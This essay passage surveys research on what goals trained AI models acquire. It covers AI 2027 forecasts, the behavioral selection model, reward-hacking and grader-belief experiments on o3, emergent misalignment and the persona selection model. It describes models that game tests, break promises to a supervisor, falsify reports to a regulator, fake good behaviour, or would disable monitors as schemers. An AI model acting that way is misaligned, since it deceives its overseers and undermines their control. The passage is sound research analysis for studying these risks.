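He treats what developers intend and what they write down as separate candidates for the model's goals. Developers may train a model on a written specification of how it should behave, but even a thousand-page document will have gaps and unintended consequences, as legal codes do. A model as capable as Agent-3 would understand what its developers meant, and might follow their intentions where the document conflicts with them. However, a company's employees may have different intentions, and these affect training only indirectly, whereas an AI grader may read the document each time it gives a score. The objection to both candidates is that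 training will gradually remove any habit of following the rules, or the intentions behind them, when doing so lowers the score.

The model could also learn a distorted version of the intended goal. Helpfulness may be easier to train than honesty, because a grader can see whether the model finished a task but may not be able to tell whether it lied. Even if the model learns to "always be honest", it may interpret this loosely enough to allow misleading statements that are literally true. Kokotajlo also imagines a specification that tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests. If Agent-3 stops to consider whether its company's research serves humanity, it has less time for the research and scores lower. Training would therefore favour a model that adopts the convenient belief that the work is good for everyone.

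Kokotajlo illustrates proxy goals with an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in mazes. They always put the cheese in the top right area during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the network ignored it and headed for the top right corner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post that accompanies Højmark and colleagues' paper, describes a better-known case, the 2022 CoinRun experiment. An agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, always at the right end of the level, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. These are toy systems, but they show that a network can learn the wrong goal even when the grader makes no mistakes. A more capable system might learn odder proxies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI trained on thousands of computer games might keep a desire to see score counters go up, and that a shiny counter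 in its office chat software would then distract it from its work. Proxies could also include things useful in almost any task, such as knowledge or resources, if the model came to want them for their own sake.

A model might also pursue reward itself. The argument is that any other goal will sometimes lead the model to earn less reward, and training will then push it towards caring more about reward. Kokotajlo distinguishes a model that wants the training process to reinforce it from one that wants to do whatever that process *would* reinforce if it were still running. Only the first has a reason to tamper with the scoring program.

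He also gives several reasons for doubt. Situations in which pursuing another goal would lower the score might be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. Most people are not obsessed with their brain's reward system, though drug addicts come close. Developers could also set traps to detect the goal, offering a high score for something they have obviously forbidden. And training scores constrain a model's behaviour only during training, so a simpler goal that earns the same scores might govern its behaviour elsewhere.

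The most alarming candidate is a goal unrelated to what training rewards. A model that wanted to make paperclips and understood its situation might perform well in training because it expected this to help it make paperclips later. Since almost any goal could motivate good performance this way, the model might end up with whichever goal was simplest to represent. Kokotajlo puts this under "other goals", along with goals that a model picks up from fiction about AI or reaches by moral reasoning.

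Finally, the model might have a mixture of goals. In a *weighted* compromise, it always balances two goals against each other, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an *if-else* compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Kokotajlo describes a corporation that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. If its compromise were weighted, it would already be giving money to relief work elsewhere.

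Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, separately estimated the chance that each candidate would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The estimates add up to more than 100% because several candidates can feature prominently at once.

| Candidate | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
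| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including generally useful things | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The forecast presents these numbers as guesses. Three people who worked on the same scenario differ by a factor of ten on how likely reward is to be a prominent goal. They come closest to agreeing on if-else mixtures, but that row is one of the least specific because it leaves out which goals the mixture contains. In a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode *50*), Lifland said that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any particular answer will probably be wrong.

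### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model", which uses the way training selects to work out which motives would survive it. One of them explained the model further in a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", something in the network that drives the network's actions. Training keeps some patterns and removes others, so the patterns most likely to influence the finished system are those that drive actions in training that lead to their own selection.

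The post describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. Fitness-seekers want to influence the system's behaviour after training as an end in itself, or they want something that leads directly to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want the same influence as a means to long-term power, which they can use for almost any further goal. Kludges are collections of proxy goals that happen to fit the training tasks, such as telling users what they want to hear and writing programs that produce only the answers the tests check for.

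A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge could all earn the full 1,000 points in the example above, but they differ in what they do later. To earn the points, a kludge would need only the habits of satisfying tests and of claiming success when there are no tests. Given the opportunity, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it or influence how its developers train the next model. A fitness-seeker might also look for creative new ways to get what it wants. According to the post, a kludge is less worrying because habits tuned to the training tasks are unlikely to lead it to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. Developers who see a model cheat on tests therefore need to know why it cheats before they can tell how dangerous it is.

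The selection model and the AI 2027 forecast overlap a good deal but differ on the intended goal. The forecast's table gives it separate rows, with chances of up to 40%. The post doesn't include it among its prominent answers, which makes sense if the grader makes mistakes, because a model that refuses to exploit them scores below one that does. A model could still end up with the intended goal, because training is finite and the mistakes may be rare, but selection does not favour it. The selection model also offers less support for Kokotajlo's argument that training pushes a model towards wanting reward. A schemer or a sufficiently complete kludge would score just as well as a reward-seeker, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. Kokotajlo has to rely on judgements about what is simple or natural for a network to learn, which is perhaps why his co-authors disagreed with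 him so much.

The post acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives through reflection, which could turn out to be the main cause of those motives. According to the post, motives will probably also change after training as AIs acquire better memory and communicate with one another, much as culture shapes a lot of what people want.

### The argument from evolution

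In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that training will miss the intended goal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to warn against expecting that selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, friendship and tasty food, and who use contraception, rather than people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Pursuing these wants led to children in the environment where they evolved, but stopped reliably doing so when circumstances changed.

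A wrong goal is a disadvantage in training only when it lowers the score. In the example above, the assistant that wanted tests to pass never scored lower than the one with the intended goal. This answers an objection mentioned in the chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, that wanting the wrong thing would be a disadvantage and training would remove it.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that the differences between training and evolution make matters worse. Natural selection had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That was too little space for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who really care about honesty, which was a simpler way to make them look honest. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts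 a network, changes billions of numbers directly and can store an enormous variety of conversational patterns, so making a model *sound* honest depends much less on making it honest. A person can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and the supplement argues that a network can likewise learn to imitate friendliness without becoming friendly.

The main reply is that developers control training in ways that nobody controlled evolution. A forum post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares developers to dog breeders. Breeders choose the animals' environment and which traits to reward, as developers choose the text, the tasks and the grader. Breeders wanted animals that get on with people, and largely got them. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever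 attack humans unprovoked. It would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to maximise their number of descendants.

The post argues that developers have further advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. A language model can also describe quite well what people want from a companion, and training can connect such concepts to its behaviour, whereas a dog's genome contains no such concepts. The post gives the example of a model that recognises when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently questions it.

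This reply defeats a simple version of the evolution argument, on which our indifference to genetic fitness shows that an AI will be indifferent to whatever its developers want, because developers, unlike evolution, can aim at something. But the post overstates the case when it says that developers have "complete control" over what they reward. They control the grader, which also rewards behaviour that only looks like what they intended. As the post acknowledges, for example, training models to please users can teach them to encourage a user's delusions. The post also doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since the dog might replace humans with ideal owners who play with it more. Unlike any dog, a sufficiently capable AI might work out what its developers were looking for and behave accordingly only while they were watching. Neither the comparison with evolution nor the one with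 dog breeding can show whether it would.

### Evidence from reward hacking

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how reward hacking in "production" training, the kind used to make commercial models, affects a model's other behaviour. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to *emergent misalignment*, where the model also misbehaves in situations unlike those it trained on. They suggest this happens because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly. The study also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what the grader rewards by permitting the hack in the instructions, so that the model can use it without learning to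 disobey.

This result is evidence that reward hacking isn't always a narrow habit, but it doesn't show why a model would misbehave elsewhere. The model might want reward, or it might have learned that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

Some models mention reward in their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published reasoning in which a model, deciding how to answer a survey about power-seeking, looked for the answer that would "maximize final reward" and wrote that it wanted to pass. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Such passages suggest that a model may be pursuing reward, but a model's written reasoning does not always match its actions, and a model can also act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down.

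### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. In the example above, only the score-seeking assistant would act differently if it learned that the grader rewarded something new.

To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. A second set reversed the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the two copies used a given style. They chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better. The documents had to give the grader and someone else opposing preferences,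 because a model told only that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt seemed risky, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, a released OpenAI model, it treated the choice as a test in one example and followed the user's preference.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On short programming tasks, the grader-pleasing model used the grader's preferred style far more often, with a gap of 81 percentage points between the two copies when the documents set the grader against users. But the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to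 its weak training and to the original model's existing preference for graders. Even so, the check failed on the most important comparison, which is a reason to trust the method more for measuring changes within one model than for measuring absolute levels.

The main experiment tested for such changes using four checkpoints (saved snapshots) from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with 36 altered copies of each and 14 sets of programming tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) an invented European law. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the others.

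To test honesty, another experiment had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewards honesty. The late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. The difference in documents thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

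These results are hard to explain if the late checkpoint had the intended goal or only a kludge of fixed habits. A habit of finishing tasks no matter what should not disappear when a model reads that graders like honesty. The researchers got a similar result from a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one, although the documents never mentioned the cheating model's tricks. For another cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

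None of this shows that the models want reward for its own sake. According to the paper, a model that follows the grader only to protect some other goal would behave the same way, so the method can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. The o3 results also come from a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short. The paper treats reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others, which fits Kokotajlo's if-else mixtures better than it fits a single overriding aim.

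Evidence about more recent models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues draw on company documents and outside tests. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping to produce the behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recorded more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

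### Training values first and rewarding the opposite

Developers might hope to prevent all this by teaching a model good values before they train it on tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They taught it rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They also taught it to prefer American companies and certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the teaching had worked. They then used reward to encourage the model to break the rules.

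In one experiment, the reward encouraged harmful answers, but only when the request was disguised as a mathematics problem. Without earlier training on the rules, the share of disguised requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. Models that had learned the rules reached 60% by then and had caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers also kept rewarding obedience to the rules on some of the other requests, the figure still reached 65%. The rule against harm apparently did not cause the delay, because a model that had learned only the other rules was slowed about as much.

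In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on a separate set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned never to game an evaluation learned to cheat as well. Those models still cheated less than the original on short written exercises unlike the programming tasks. The researchers suggest that rewards which can be earned by cheating may be one factor in recent incidents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's servers by OpenAI agents.

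The earlier lessons clearly affected how the models justified their harmful answers. The models that had learned the rules preceded 92% of these answers with an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv (an improvised knife) is "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reward training, did this for only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem. This looks very much like the distorted specification that Kokotajlo predicted, in which the model keeps the rule but interprets it in a way that lets the model earn reward. It is also harder to detect than open disobedience, because a developer who asked such a model whether it should avoid harm might well get the right answer.

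## Motives learned from human writing

A language model has already learned to continue text that people wrote before reward training begins. One model excused a harmful answer by calling a shiv a small weapon. People make excuses like this all the time, and the model's training text must have contained thousands of them. Bostrom's list of ways to predict a machine's motives included inheritance from a scanned brain, but not from human writing.

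### From predicting text to playing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) how a chatbot could get its apparent motives from text. They work at Anthropic, so they know the Claude models unusually well but also have a stake in how people see those models.

During pre-training, a network learns to predict text, which requires some grasp of what each document is about. In one example story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. A network can't continue this story sensibly unless it keeps track of what each character knows and wants. After training on enough documents, it can do the same for politicians, forum users, murderers in novels and robots in films. A persona is a character of this kind, with apparent traits and aims, that the network can enact.

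Developers then turn the network into a chatbot by giving it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next line. This works to some extent without further training. In 2021, for example, Askell and colleagues did it by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. In the last stage, post-training, developers adjust the network so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The reward training described above is part of this stage.

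The idea that a chatbot's personality belongs to a character predates the 2026 paper. Jacob Andreas and a pseudonymous writer called janus both discussed versions of it in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role players in 2023. On the role-play view, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off is playing a character who would beg. The plea is evidence about the character and about stories with such characters, but the network itself doesn't have to want anything.

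The persona selection model also predicts how training changes the character. If developers train the network to give a certain answer to a certain request, Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Its apparent motives would therefore depend on which characters the network learned from text and on what later training implies about which one the Assistant is.

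We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the network initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to it being a careless one and 1% to it being malicious. A careful programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1% of programs, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 80%. The developers then train the network on a program with a security hole that nobody asked for. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a hole gives 0.009, 0.018 and 0.008, so the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 23%. A second such program raises it to about 63%. If the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, all three programmers would be about equally likely to supply one, and the probabilities would hardly change.

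Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the strictest version of this comparison, in which post-training only updates such probabilities. But the comparison shows why a few narrow lessons could change a model's behaviour broadly.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found the same effect, called emergent misalignment, after reward hacking.

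This is hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal that the training rewarded, because insecure code doesn't help anyone take over the world. The persona selection model explains it easily. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, and malicious people in human writing want other bad things too. The same reasoning covers a case without malice. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The model seems to have inferred that its character lives in that period.

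Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by breaking its internal activity down into "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Several features became more active in copies of the model that had become misaligned. The researchers named the one with the most control over the misbehaviour the "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when they artificially strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. In ordinary documents, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning had apparently steered the model towards a type of character it had already learned, rather than creating a new motive.

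Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar internal directions for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. A model's internal activity shifted along the same direction whether it acquired the trait from training or from instructions in its prompt. We would expect this if training and prompting both work by changing which character the network is writing.

When researchers train a model on the same insecure programs but have the user ask for insecure code, as in the inoculation prompting described in the previous section, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The result counts against the theory that bad programs simply damage the network, since the programs are the same in both cases.

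The persona explanation, however, can fit too many different results. A programmer who writes insecure code could be malicious, careless or joking, and the theory doesn't predict which of these characters training will produce. In the example above, the result depended on starting probabilities that nobody knows how to measure for a real model. The theory could even account for the evidence that o3 came to follow its grader, because a pupil who cares only about marks is a familiar character. Experiments that intervene on a model's internals, as Wang and colleagues' did, are therefore more convincing than stories about what kind of person would do a given thing.

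### Human habits and robot clichés

Chatbots also behave in ways that would be odd for a machine that hadn't learned from humans. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

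Some of this likeness is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the paper, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to chat and respond warmly. But it is hard to see why any developer would reward a model for claiming to wear a blazer, or for panicking in a way that makes it play worse, so these behaviors seem more likely to have come from human writing.

Human writing also contains motives that no human has. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. It gave the goal as making paperclips, Bostrom's example of an unfamiliar motive. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal in particular, whereas stories about AI takeover mention it constantly. The test shows that a model can pick up an inhuman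 goal by reading about one. It isn't evidence that Claude wants paperclips, since the opening words strongly prompted it to write as a villain.

A machine that learns its motives from human writing will not necessarily have human motives, because that writing also describes AIs. The Assistant is an AI, so the model may base the Assistant's motives on fictional AIs such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions matter by varying how often they appeared in the pre-training text. After post-training, the assistant behaved worse if the text had contained more descriptions of badly behaved AIs, and better if it had contained more descriptions of well-behaved ones. For this reason, Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs, especially AIs with traits that fiction rarely supplies, such as comfort with being switched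 off or the ability to coordinate with many copies of themselves.

One pattern is harder to trace to any character. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, their conversations tended to drift towards gratitude and spiritual themes, according to the model's system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model), which Anthropic published in May 2025. Anthropic called this pattern "spiritual bliss". People do have spiritual longings, but few become rapturous whenever they are left alone with someone similar. The two copies did not seem to be pursuing a goal either. Perhaps each was playing a warm and agreeable character who answered warmth with slightly more warmth, and there was no user to change the subject. If so, the bliss was a product of the conversation and not of an underlying desire. This is a guess, and other explanations could fit.

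Chatbots also make mistakes that no person would. Some have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8 immediately after confirming it in its private reasoning. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. On their view, the network is trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. This reply is reasonable, but it means that inhuman mistakes can hardly ever count against the theory. Better evidence against it would be a model doing something inhuman skilfully, such as using the digits in its answers to send coded messages that served none of the Assistant's purposes.

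### What might lie behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, a neural network produces its lines, and Marks and colleagues are unsure whether that network has aims of its own. At one end of the range of views they describe is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. At the other end, the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant as it would any other program and has no wants. If the second view is right, making the character safe is enough to make the AI safe.

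There are possibilities in between. In one of their hypothetical examples, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics but to answer knowledgeably about everything else. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions the Olympics. In the second case, Bob is sincere and Alice never gets the question, so the system deceives people although neither character lies. A researcher who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

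The main argument for the operating-system view is that reuse is easy. Evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers, and training probably also tends to adapt what a network already has. A network that can already simulate thousands of agents with different goals has little need to develop another kind of agent to answer users' questions. Comparisons of networks before and after post-training give this some support. Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained network. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret, in which case the evidence would exaggerate how much carries over.

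The researchers also tested what a trained model does when it is not writing as the Assistant. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. They saw no sign of a hidden agent pursuing a goal.

Another test gave less support to the operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a message in which the *user* tosses a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would get a harmless problem about dice, and if tails, it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same network before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't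 supposed to be writing. The network might have adopted those preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into the network's other characters. The result doesn't show which happened, but it does rule out the idea that post-training leaves a pure predictor behind.

Much of this may not carry over to a superintelligence. Networks that learned chess and Go purely by reinforcement, without human games to copy, became better than any human, so training can produce skilled goal-directed behaviour without a character. The more post-training developers do, the more opportunity there is for this to happen in language models. Marks and colleagues report an impression that their theory did not become less useful during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They expect human characters to be less help to a network that has to run hundreds of factories or interpret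 data from senses people don't have. Human writing also contains no accurate portrait of a superintelligence, because its authors had none to observe.

### Neither human nor mechanical

Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning from human text does little to make an AI humanlike inside. They compare the AI to a sober person who can predict what drunk people say. This is a good objection to inferring human feelings from human-sounding words, but a chatbot's predictions are also its behavior. Someone who always drives exactly as they predict a drunk would drive is as dangerous as the drunk. Their being sober matters for safety if they might decide to stop pretending, so the objection depends on something like the shoggoth, an alien mind behind the humanlike character.

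*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is equally critical of the opposite mistake, "mechanomorphism", which means expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, declared that a machine would never beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996, an early version of Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch a year later. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions for ones that won, and this produced moves that seemed inspired, even though it had no human intuition or passion for chess.

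Yudkowsky and Soares see both mistakes as versions of the assumption that a mind must be humanlike to work. People who make the first mistake see that a machine works and conclude that it is humanlike, while those who make the second see that it isn't humanlike and conclude that it can't work. A companion page, *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, adds that running on a computer doesn't make thought computer-like, just as human thought need not resemble the chemistry of neurotransmitters.

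They apply this to arguments on their own side too. They reject the story in which an AI blindly wipes out humanity while carrying out a task, like a runaway lawnmower, because a superintelligence would know that nobody wanted this. They also reject the story in which AIs take revenge for being made to work without pay, because it assumes, without further argument, that an AI would have humanlike emotions.

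According to the persona selection model, a network that represents the Assistant as a mistreated worker may produce a resentful Assistant, because people in human writing resent forced labour. That Assistant might then sabotage its developer. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if its interests mattered morally, whether or not they do. They haven't seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, though they have seen it express discomfort about being a commercial product. An AI could learn vengefulness from its training text, even though Yudkowsky and Soares are right that vengefulness doesn't come with intelligence. An AI that competently acted out revenge would do the same damage whether or not it felt vengeful.

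In the journal *AI & Society*, Estep argued in 2025 that AI takeover scenarios also rest on anthropomorphic bias. Some popular warnings do seem open to this criticism. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos in January that AI agents can acquire the will to survive, and that evolution shows that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". It concludes that people are much more afraid of a machine that wants things than of one that knows things.

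Harari's appeal to evolution is weak for the reason Heylighen gave, that language models have no ancestors whose desire to live helped them survive. But nearly every character in human writing wants to live, so a model could learn to act as if it did too. Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't need a human love of life, since it stays in existence only to make more paperclips. Estep's criticism therefore applies to takeover stories that assume a machine would want to survive just because humans do, but not to those in which it learns to act that way from human writing or survives to serve another goal.

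### How much likeness safety requires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, everyone in this dispute might be asking for AIs to be more humanlike than safety requires. The essay is largely a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and Carlsmith wrote it shortly before he started a job at Anthropic.

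He reconstructs their argument as follows. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Such an AI would most want a world that humans would consider worthless. A superintelligence could take over and get the world it most wants. So building one with current methods leads to a worthless world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first step. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harm" mean early in their training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He also complains that people who worry about AI often count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count ordinary good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote, in November 2025, models had mostly misbehaved for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting values their developers had given them. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that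 we would find their motives very strange if we really understood them.

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument assumes an AI's values must be exactly right. That would be true of what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, which reshapes the future as it thinks best and accepts no correction. A small error in its values could have enormous consequences, because the AI would push everything as far as it could in the wrong direction. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which is roughly what researchers mean by "corrigible" AI. Such an AI needs reliable motives about its own actions. It might refuse to lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later, whereas an AI that cared only about outcomes would tell one lie to prevent the five.

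Carlsmith argues that motives learned from human writing can be somewhat strange without being dangerous. Certain doctored pictures fool image classifiers but wouldn't fool a person, so the classifiers clearly don't recognise cats the way humans do. They still do well on most new photographs. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation in which schmonesty permits something catastrophic. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched examples, and we don't usually take that as a sign that one of them will cheat us.

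He suspects that the difference between following rules and pursuing outcomes matters here. Deciding whether an unfamiliar photograph shows a cat is easier than producing the most catlike image possible, because optimizing for catlikeness exploits any flaw in one's concept of a cat. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. If an AI uses its concept of honesty in this way, small errors in the concept should do less harm.

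This part of the argument seems too optimistic when an AI has a strong reason to get round the rule. Suppose it has to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law. Any gap between its concept of lawbreaking and ours could then be profitable, so it would be looking for gaps whenever it looked for profit. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, and that making the rule absolute could leave the AI too anxious about breaking it to be useful. He replies that even an AI with perfectly human concepts would have the problem. But a strange concept probably has more gaps, or at least gaps that people are less likely to foresee. The excuse about the shiv shows how reward can push a model towards such a gap during training.

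Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers may be able to avoid this by increasing an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then training and testing it at its new level before giving it any important work. This would require developers to know which opportunities the AI has. It would also fail if the AI were faking good behaviour, which Carlsmith worries about a great deal.

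Carlsmith is optimistic mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people find safer ways of building more powerful ones. He regards a full superintelligence with strange, poorly understood drives as "extremely scary" and wants developers to avoid having to rely on one. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a machine would almost certainly be fatal. Carlsmith thinks it might not be, but agrees that nobody should want to test this.

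## Whether capable models have stable goals at all

A trained AI system might pursue one goal when writing programs and another when giving advice, or its choices might not serve any goal. People who debate whether an advanced AI's motives would be human or alien usually assume that it would have some definite motive.

### Consistent and circular choices

Suppose an AI can choose between translating a poem, checking a tax return and sorting photographs. If it picks the poem over the tax return, the tax return over the photographs and the poem over the photographs, its choices fit a ranking. If it makes the same first two choices but picks the photographs over the poem, its choices go in a circle. Whichever job it gets, it would rather have another, so we can't say which one it wants most.

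Preferences are coherent if they are complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (they never go in a circle). A utility function can then represent them by giving preferred options higher numbers. For example, if an agent prefers the poem to the tax return and the tax return to the photographs, the function could assign them 3, 2 and 1. If the agent also prefers the photographs to the poem, no numbers work, because the poem would need a higher number than itself.

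So far the numbers only show the order of the agent's preferences, so 100, 2 and 1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. Their sizes matter once the agent chooses between gambles. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between the poem and the photographs is worth 2 on average, the same as the tax return. With 100, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 50.5, and the agent should much prefer it to the tax return. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest average utility is called an expected utility maximiser, and most stories about paperclip machines describe this kind of agent.

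### Fitting a utility function to a model

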